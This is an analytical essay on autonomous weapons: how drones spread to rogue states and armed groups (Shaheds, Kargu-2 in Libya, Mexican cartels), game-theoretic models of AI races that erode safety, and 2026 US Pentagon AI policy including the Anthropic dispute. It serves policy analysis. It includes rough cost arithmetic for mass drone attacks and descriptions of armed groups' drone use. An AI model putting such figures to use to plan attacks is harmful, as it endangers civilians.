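Iran's Shahed attack drones spread from a weaker country to a stronger one, the reverse of what people assume when they fear that major powers will arm rogue states. Goxho (2026), in a brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, describes the drones as Iranian-designed and Iranian-exported. Iran, which American governments have long called a rogue state, developed them under sanctions and supplied them to Russia, a nuclear power, which has used them against Ukrainian cities.

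Iran's Shaheds show that a middle-sized economy under heavy sanctions can produce long-range drones that a major power wants to buy. American restraint would not have prevented this, because Iran was one of the countries in RUSI's study that built its own drones. However, most Shaheds fly to preset coordinates, so they do not show that Iran can build fully autonomous weapons.

Iran also backs armed groups. One of them, the Iraqi militia Kataib Hezbollah, killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone on 28 January 2024. According to Global ECCO, these were the first recorded American deaths from an enemy drone.

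Such sponsorship is only part of how armed groups come to use drones. Chávez's *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* covers 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019. Iranian sponsorship made a group significantly more likely to use drones, but ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Drug-trafficking groups and groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to have them. The data end before the war in Ukraine made small attack drones common, so the relative importance of these factors may have changed.

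Skills can spread through the same ties. Goxho writes that Ukrainian specialists are training rebels in northern Mali to use fibre-optic drones against Russian forces there. The rebels need this training more than any secret technology, and an export rule limited to hardware would not cover it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case of an autonomous weapon in a small war is still disputed. In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkey's help, was fighting the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo on the country, reported that piloted drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

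News outlets took this to mean that a robot had hunted and killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not claimed that. Its "or" leaves open which drones carried out which attacks, and a drone that can work without a data link may still have one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone.

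Turkish officials deny that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, said an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying the story. Their denials also fit poorly with STM's marketing, which advertised on-board machine learning that could engage vehicles and people.

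Outside experts disagree too. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces an article from The Verge that quotes several of them. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. Without the drone's software or its operators' testimony, the question will probably remain unresolved.

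How the weapons reached Libya is much clearer. The UN embargo was a form of joint restraint on exports because it bound every member state. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations. It also recorded a delivery of the radar-hunting Harpy to the same side, without naming who was responsible. If the panel identified the Harpy correctly, a fully autonomous weapon entered the civil war in breach of the embargo, whatever the Kargu-2 did.

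Haftar's side also had foreign drones. The panel found that in February 2020 the UAE moved at least nine Wing Loong II drones, a Chinese model, from a base in Libya to one in Egypt. The UAE had been using its aircraft to support Haftar, so a Chinese sale to a wealthy state gave air power to a force fighting a recognised government.

Enforcement of the embargo was weak. In June 2020 a European naval mission tried three times to inspect a cargo ship bound for Libya, and three Turkish frigates blocked each attempt. The ship then unloaded secretly at the port of Misrata.

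The war in Libya supports the concern that states will supply these weapons to armed groups. Neither side built these drones, and both depended on foreign governments that wanted them to win. The arms embargo did not stop those governments. If Turkey and the UAE had complied with it, though, neither side could probably have replaced the larger drones with civilian ones.

### Drone attacks in Mexico

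Mexico's cartels have needed no state supplier. In October 2017 police seized an armed commercial drone at a traffic stop, one of the first such finds in the country. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* gives the defence ministry's count of drone attacks in the years that followed:

| Period | Attacks |
|---|---|
| **2020** | 5 |
| **2021** | 107 |
| **2022** | 233 |
| **First half of 2023** | 260 |

Later figures are less consistent. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026), drawing on the ministry's records and independent monitors, puts the total from 2020 to 2026 at more than 1,000. The ministry had counted 605 by mid-2023. If the true total is close to 1,000, attacks have become much less frequent since then, but it could also be much higher. In October 2026 the defence secretary said attacks had fallen but gave no figures or dates, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa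 reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones*. A month earlier, the Associated Press' *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026) had described the practice as growing.

Counting methods probably explain some of the disagreement. Zócalo's *Narcodrones* reports that a Towson University study found only about 220 incidents between 2021 and 2025. Semanario ZETA gives 221 "lethal" incidents but only 77 deaths for the same years, so the 221 may be all the incidents in one database, including those in which nobody died. On any of these counts, drones kill far fewer people in Mexico than guns do. CSIS argues that armed groups use drones largely to spread fear, and in 2023 repeated attacks drove about 600 people from one town in the state of Guerrero.

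The cartels get their drones from the civilian market. CSIS notes that criminal groups have no manufacturing base and adapt commercial models, although investigators know little about who sells them. China is a likely source, because its company DJI has about 70 percent of the world market. CSIS recommends targeting these supply chains. Unlike the limits in a weapons treaty, such controls would have to cover cameras and hobby drones that millions of people use harmlessly.

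No major power's autonomous weapons programme visibly contributed to this growth. Kempkey and colleagues mention reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues judge that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

Mexico is therefore good evidence that armed groups adopt cheap drones quickly, but only weak evidence that they will adopt autonomous ones. A pilot with a camera feed can pick out a rival or a police post, and Bogosian argues that a pilot is cheaper and more reliable than software for deliberate killings. That advantage could shrink as jamming spreads. CSIS describes a photograph of a Sinaloa Cartel member carrying a jammer that sells for about $100,000. Jamming gave armies in Ukraine a strong reason to automate,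 and cartels that jam each other's drones would have some of the same reason.

The problem has also spread beyond Mexico. Colombia recorded its first death from a drone attack in July 2024 and at least 11 more in the first five months of 2025. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a raid by some 2,500 officers during which a bomb aimed at the security forces fell from the air. Governments are buying defences in response. Colombia has spent $25 million on equipment to protect its bases.

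### The cost of a mass attack

Cost partly determines whether armed groups could use autonomous drones to kill on a scale that now requires an army. Aguirre assumed that a factory could mass-produce small lethal drones for $100 each and that half would succeed, so each death would take two drones and cost $200. He doubled that to allow for delivery, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He compared this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop and at least tens of millions per warhead.

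Bogosian's main objection was that no armed group could produce hundreds of thousands of such drones. He added that in 2020 a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer models that could fly several kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a drone would take half an hour to cover ten kilometres, which would give people time to raise the alarm. Most people are also indoors or in vehicles at any moment.

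Aguirre answered that Bogosian was assuming that attackers would stop improving while defenders protected every vulnerable place. He also thought that the expense of so much protection, and the fear that made it necessary, would be serious drawbacks of allowing the weapons. Bogosian replied that defenders' drones will improve if attackers' drones do.

Prices since then support Bogosian's position. Small attack drones in Ukraine typically cost several hundred dollars, and the minicomputer in a drone like the Molniya costs a few hundred more. At an assumed $800 per drone, Aguirre's method gives $3,200 per death and $320 million for 100,000 deaths. If only a fifth of the drones succeeded, the figures would be $8,000 and $800 million. That is still far below the cost of a nuclear programme, so a higher price makes the weapon harder for armed groups to afford, but a state could still afford it.

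Drone production has grown sharply, which supports Aguirre's argument about states. His estimate implies 200,000 drones, and Ukraine was already building that many about every five weeks in 2024. RUSI (2025) reported that Ukraine planned to procure millions of small attack and interceptor drones by 2026. Such drones also fly farther now, routinely ten kilometres or more. But most have human pilots, and a swarm of 200,000 that chose its own targets would be far harder to achieve than the same number of separate flights.

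The objection about scale still holds for armed groups. Mexico's cartels are rich and have years of experience, yet the counts suggest somewhat more than 1,000 attacks in six years. A group that buys its drones in shops or through smugglers would struggle to collect 200,000 unnoticed. Much smaller attacks could still do serious harm, and neither the price nor the need for industrial scale would prevent them.

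Controlling components may work better than controlling finished weapons. RUSI found that drone makers everywhere depend on Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors, and that China dominates production of the magnets inside the motors. This dependence gives Beijing unusual power to decide who can build drones in large numbers, although other countries are slowly starting to make the parts. China has tightened limits on exports to Ukraine while more parts go to Russia. American restraint in weapons would have little effect on a market that China supplies.

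The first fully autonomous drones that investigators recover from an armed group could provide strong evidence about whether restraint by major powers keeps the weapons from such groups. If the targeting software came from a military product, that will support the view that major powers' programmes end up arming everyone else. If it is public vision software running on a small computer bought in a shop, a ban on military programmes would have done little to stop the group. For rogue states, the most useful comparison would be between governments that want the weapons equally badly but differ in whether anyone will sell to them. If those without a seller get the weapons years later than the others, export restraint is worth having even when it eventually fails.

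## Why rivals may field less safe systems

An army can make an autonomous drone safer by testing it for another six months, or by programming it to break off whenever it is unsure of its target. The extra testing delays the drone, and the extra caution makes it miss more real targets. Researchers call the capability or speed a developer must give up for a given gain in safety the safety-performance trade-off. Rivals who fear coming second may all field less safe weapons, even if each would prefer that everybody took more care.

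### A race in which risk buys speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were thinking of teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but thought the model could apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

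A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − Δ, since it has to make up the gap by taking more risk. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

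(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2, enmity makes a great difference:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.8 | 20% |
| **0.5** | 0.4 | 60% |
| **1** | 0.2 | 80% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that raised its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5 would lose to a less careful laggard, which could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning at that level is worth more to the laggard than the 0.25 it would get from losing. In this model the laggard never builds anything, but its willingness to take risks limits how careful the leader can be.

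The formula gives some support to "compete and lead". Doubling the lead to 0.4 at the same enmity would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, because a country that is far ahead can be careful without falling behind. But the lead has to come from greater capability, since a country that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

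### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters more and risk-taking matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
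|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, partly because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

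More information can also make a race more dangerous, because a team that sees a rival just behind it has a strong reason to skimp on safety. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether skimping would change the result. But when enmity is low and skill matters less, as in the two-team race with µ at 1, full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to dangerous military technologies and added luck. In their version, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and its advantage depends on a quantity called decisiveness, *m*. A state that is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting safety wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. When decisiveness is low, giving up safety does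 little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states mostly keep it. They found that states knowing each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, raises the risk only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, it starts to raise the risk at an *m* of about 6.

They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable but kept worrying. The United States had also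 entered the war by 1942, so greater certainty can't fully explain these decisions.

A lead in drone technology is probably not very decisive most of the time. In Ukraine, an advantage tends to last only until the other side finds a countermeasure, and nobody wins the war by being first with a particular guidance program. But the pressure to cut corners on safety depends on how decisive governments believe a lead would be, so a government that believed autonomous swarms would settle a war over Taiwan in its first week would feel more of that pressure.

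### Races that go on

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once, but weapons programmes last for years, and governments can react to each other during that time.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both companies face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low and slow down out of self-interest if it is high, while at levels in between either pattern can last. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Transparency therefore helps in this model, although it can be harmful in the Armstrong model. In a continuing race, a rival can still respond to what it learns, which makes cheating less attractive.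 Weapons programmes look more like the continuing race, but the relevant capability in autonomous weapons is software that rivals can't easily see.

The models also differ on when a race is most dangerous. In the Armstrong model with known capabilities, the danger is greatest when the teams are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that the most dangerous point depends on how hostile the rivals are. If hostility is moderate, a state that is behind waits, and uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If hostility is high, a capable laggard gambles to catch up, so the shared risk falls if it draws level. The paper also found that making a technology safer can backfire, since states may respond by deploying a riskier version of it. For example, an army with a more accurate vision model might decide that it no longer needs an operator to confirm each target.

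*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-wrote, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the Armstrong model, a team with the highest enmity minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can be far worse than losing, even to a bitter enemy. If two states both believe this, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If they fear disaster somewhat less, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. Two evenly matched states with little fear of disaster both race.

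There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people facing the 90% maximum did not play more safely than those facing 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so and, less clearly, if they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only by exploring the data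 afterwards, and the players were not military leaders, so I would not rely heavily on the result.

Two economic models separate the effect of rivalry from other causes of carelessness. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when an industry's fixed resources are split among more companies, the companies shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative case with three AI companies, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, against about 4% under a common rule on research. Ending only the contest would close over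 90% of that gap. In a second case, where full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, it would close 69% of the gap. The contest's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, because the two causes reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second.

### Reliability as part of performance

This reasoning may not apply to weapons, because an unreliable weapon harms its owner. Bogosian argues that armies won't adopt a machine that can't tell friend from enemy, and that they already have reasons to secure their weapons against hacking. If that is right, reliability is part of a weapon's performance, and an arms race should improve it.

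Bogosian's evidence is the Phalanx gun, which has caused two accidental deaths. Manual guns would have needed extra crew, of whom an estimated 2.5 would have died. That estimate uses the death rate from incidents on four ships, where 71 of about a thousand crew died, or roughly 7%. The difference is too small to show that automation saved lives, but the figures do suggest that the gun has not been especially dangerous. The Phalanx is also a favourable case, because the crew can watch it and it fires close to its own ship, where a mistake is likely to hurt the owner's side.

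Whether the objection works depends on who suffers when a weapon fails. A drone that crashes, misses a real tank or attacks its own side harms its owner immediately. Competition gives the owner a strong reason to fix such faults, so Bogosian's argument is convincing for these faults.

This argument is much less convincing for failures that fall on civilians or on soldiers trying to surrender. Bogosian's argument about uniforms assumes that a drone must recognise friendly troops to spare them. But an army can protect its troops more simply by allowing the drone to attack only beyond the front line, which does not protect the civilians who live there. Aguirre similarly argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that it may be far easier to build a weapon that kills enemies effectively than one that also obeys the laws of war.

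Suppose a hundred drones hit 60 enemy vehicles and four wrong ones, and a stricter confidence rule would prevent all four mistakes but reduce the enemy vehicles hit to 54. If the four were the army's own trucks, and it considers losing one five times as important as destroying an enemy vehicle, the rule would prevent losses equivalent to 20 hits while giving up only six. But if they were civilian cars, and the army gives each the same weight as one enemy vehicle, it would leave the rule out because it would be giving up six hits to prevent the equivalent of four. A race makes the army even less likely to adopt the rule if commanders come to value the six lost hits more highly. However, an army that cared little about civilians would leave the rule out even without a race.

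Bogosian replies that Western armies treat protecting civilians as a military goal, and that more brutal armies would do less harm with obedient machines than with undisciplined soldiers. The reply is partly persuasive, but it depends on what commanders order, because a machine that carries out a careless order is no safer than a soldier who does.

A weapon's owner may not know about its rare failures. Suppose a drone attacks something far outside its intended area once in every 10,000 flights. An army that flew 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of never seeing this, and could honestly call the drone reliable. If it then launched 200,000 of them, it should expect about 20 such attacks. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 test flights without a failure. Even those would help only if they resembled battle, where an enemy tries to create conditions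 that the designers never thought of.

A rival's progress makes it harder to justify waiting for 30,000 flights, though it can occasionally encourage waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead companies to deploy too early, but also that some may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Countries that are not at war could similarly learn from failures in Ukraine, if the armies there made them public.

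Of these failures, a rare one that starts a clash between major powers comes closest to the shared disaster in the Armstrong model. Ordinary targeting errors mostly hurt one side or bystanders, which limits how far the model applies. This is only partly reassuring, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model rivals slow down out of fear of a common disaster, and governments that see only small or one-sided risks have less reason to slow down.

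### Predictable weapons and clever enemies

Aguirre describes a problem that better engineering might not solve. Commanders want to know what an autonomous weapon will do, but an enemy who also knows can set a trap. A drone that always attacks the highest-scoring tank will attack a good enough decoy. A radar crew can make an attacking Harpy break off by switching off the radar.

The designer can respond by making the drone vary its behaviour or adapt during the mission. Suppose a drone can approach by two routes and the enemy can guard only one. If the drone always takes the same route, the enemy will guard it, so the drone does best to choose at random. Its own commander then can't predict its route either. Random routes are fairly harmless, but it is more dangerous to let the drone improvise about what counts as a target, because earlier test results may no longer describe how it behaves.

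An army could randomise a drone's route and timing but set firm limits on the area, duration and kinds of target. This makes the conflict narrower than Aguirre suggests, though it doesn't end it. An enemy who learns that a drone never fires within 200 metres of a hospital can park its launchers there. The army must then either accept the disadvantage or loosen the limit, and a side that is losing will be tempted to loosen it.

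### Fighting too fast for people to stop

Aguirre expects the same competition to favour speed. A weapon that observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent has an advantage, so each side shortens the time people have to step in. When autonomous weapons face each other, a single error could grow into a battle before either government knows about it.

How far an exchange of fire grows depends on how strongly the weapons respond. Suppose a patrol drone near a disputed border mistakes another country's drone for an attacker and fires. If each attack provokes 0.8 attacks in reply on average, the exchange dies out after a total of about five attacks. If each provokes 1.5 and each round takes five seconds, nearly 400 attacks will have occurred after a minute, provided both sides have enough weapons nearby. An officer who needs that minute to find out what is happening would be too late to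 prevent them.

Designers could keep the figure below one by making their weapons respond with less force than they receive. But a side that did this alone would lose the skirmish if its opponent's weapons hit back harder. Aguirre's main worry is that an ability to hold back becomes a military disadvantage.

Bogosian compares such clashes to the sudden stock market crashes that automated trading can cause, which often don't lead to recessions. An important difference is that a stock exchange can halt trading for everybody, while nobody has that power over two armies. Governments could still choose to stop after the first minute, which might be easier if only machines had been destroyed. Fast defences might also discourage surprise attacks, since an attacker could no longer count on slow human reactions.

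Such a clash would be most dangerous during a wider crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. They also worry that because AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, two governments could each expect to win. There is no recorded clash between major powers against which to test these arguments about how the weapons would behave.

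### The price of safety

The most important assumption is that giving up safety improves a weapon's performance. In the Armstrong model, complete safety lowers capability by one point. If it lowered capability by *k* points, the leader would, by the same reasoning, choose a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% when *k* is 1, 60% when *k* is 0.5, and zero when *k* is 0.2 or less. If safety improved performance, as Bogosian argues, even bitter rivals would choose to be completely safe.

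Kempkey and colleagues likewise think that the pressure to deploy unsafe AI in wartime depends on how steep this trade-off is, and on whether it outweighs armies' preference for reliable and predictable systems. The answer is unlikely to be the same for all weapons. Preventing crashes may have no net downside, while sparing civilians means fewer hits and finding rare faults takes months of testing.

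Armies could measure much of this. They could fly the same drone over the same course with and without a safeguard, such as a confidence rule, a limit on the search area or an operator's veto. In each trial, they would record how many real targets the drone hit, how long it took, and whether its mistakes would have hurt its own side or somebody else. An opposing team should try to fool the drone both with and without the safeguard, since a safeguard that barely reduces performance on a quiet test range may reduce it a lot against an enemy who knows about it.

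Battlefield records would show whether commanders behave as the model assumes. If units loosen their drones' settings when they are losing ground, and hits and civilian deaths both rise, the trade-off is real and competition is making it worse. If they keep the settings because looser ones waste drones, Bogosian is closer to the truth. Both methods would miss most rare failures. The best evidence for those would be reports of near misses, which armies would have to collect over many thousands of flights and be willing to share.

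## What competition has done to testing and to developers' limits

If rivalry leads governments to trade safety for speed, the effect should already be visible in how they test military AI and how they treat suppliers who ask for limits. The United States offers the best evidence because its officials, courts and auditors publish much more than those in China or Russia. The American record is mixed. The Pentagon has shrunk its independent test office and excluded a developer that kept limits on its model, while the White House and a Senate committee have asked for more testing.

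### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not estimate either risk or define "alignment". If he meant what AI researchers mean by the term, he was accepting that some systems would not do exactly what commanders intend.

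Four of his orders bear directly on safety:

- Troops should get the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly, with authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes data sharing, hiring, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification".
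- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026, officials had to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

In his order about blockers, Hegseth may have wanted to remove whatever slows testing, or he may have seen testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. He added that officials should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

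The incentives in the memo may matter more than its wording. The department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them monthly. Seven leading projects had six months to give users a first demonstration. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Hegseth ordered no measure of errors or accidents, so officials who want a high ranking have a reason to test less, even if nobody tells them to.

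The 30-day target limits what testers can learn. Suppose a team can run 500 realistic trials of a new model each day. If it sees no dangerous failure in 30 days, or 15,000 trials, it can be 95% confident that such failures happen less often than about once in 5,000 uses. After 180 days without a failure, it could put the limit at about one in 30,000. When the next model arrives, the team has to start again, because the old results may not apply to it.

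One failure in 5,000 uses hardly matters when a model drafts emails, but it could matter a great deal when a model recommends targets. The strategy covers both kinds of work. One project gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, and another develops AI agents for managing battles. Hegseth also ordered faster work on simulation, which could let testers run many more trials in a month, though a simulator includes only the enemy tricks its designers thought of.

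### What happened to the weapons directive

Hegseth's memo never mentions Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so it did not cancel the senior reviews that the directive requires. But because the directive is not a statute, a board that waives non-statutory requirements might be able to waive those reviews. Hegseth also told the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memo. There is no public evidence that the board has waived a review of an autonomous weapon.

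The directive's future is less certain. The White House memo of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how a "relatively obscure" document became central to an argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards.

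Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the timetable a week after the president signed the memo. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. A host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He thought an enemy who wanted that outcome might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the United States had fielded in a hurry.

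Gallego's argument implies that more kinds of failure hurt a weapon's owner. If the United States can lose an air base by killing foreign civilians, commanders have a selfish reason to prevent those deaths too. But the official who decides how long to test a drone may not be the one who has to negotiate for the base.

The Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons go through the reviews, DefenseScoop notes, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies the directive. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the natural reading was that the military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. It said there were no known reports to the contrary, but also no official statement that would settle the matter. Some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

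### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions, and is independent of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying this would remove duplicated work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

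Total testing will not necessarily fall by as much, because the armed services and manufacturers do most of it themselves. They will look hard for faults that make a drone crash or miss, but they have less reason to spend months on a rare fault that might delay their own programme. An independent office is most useful for investigating those rare faults.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI weapons and other Pentagon projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The surveyed projects included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

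Bureaucracy Times, a less established outlet, gives more findings from the audit in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It reports that the office overseeing AI had 70% fewer staff than it needed, nearly half of the department's responsible AI plan was unfinished, and the main coordinating council went months without meeting.

Competition with China may not have caused these problems. The plan dates from 2022, so some of the delay probably came before Hegseth's strategy, and bureaucracies often neglect plans even without a foreign rival. Still, the department was demanding monthly progress reports on its AI projects while the office meant to oversee AI was short of staff.

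Later orders kept up the pressure for speed. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He also wants a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

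The officials setting up the command say its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and to "win the cost exchange", meaning that an enemy should spend more on each exchange of fire than the United States does. They plan to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December. They note that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the laws they want. A single command could apply one testing standard to drones that now fall under many offices. It could also make the same people responsible for fielding drones quickly and for judging whether they are ready.

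### The Anthropic dispute

Before 2026, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to reconstruct most of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
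|---|---|
| **January** | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. |
| **24 February** | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept such terms by 27 February. |
| **26 February** | Anthropic refuses. |
| **3 March** | Hegseth formally determines that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk". |
| **6 March** | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
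| **August** | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on a parallel designation. |
| **25 September** | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. |
| **13 October** | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The two courts applied different laws to separate designations, so both rulings could stand. The California court found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

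A majority of the appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for regarding Claude as a national security risk covered by a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to the same law firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger. Judge Henderson dissented.

Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It adds that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

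The ruling was still in force on 20 November, and the petition was pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. That court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

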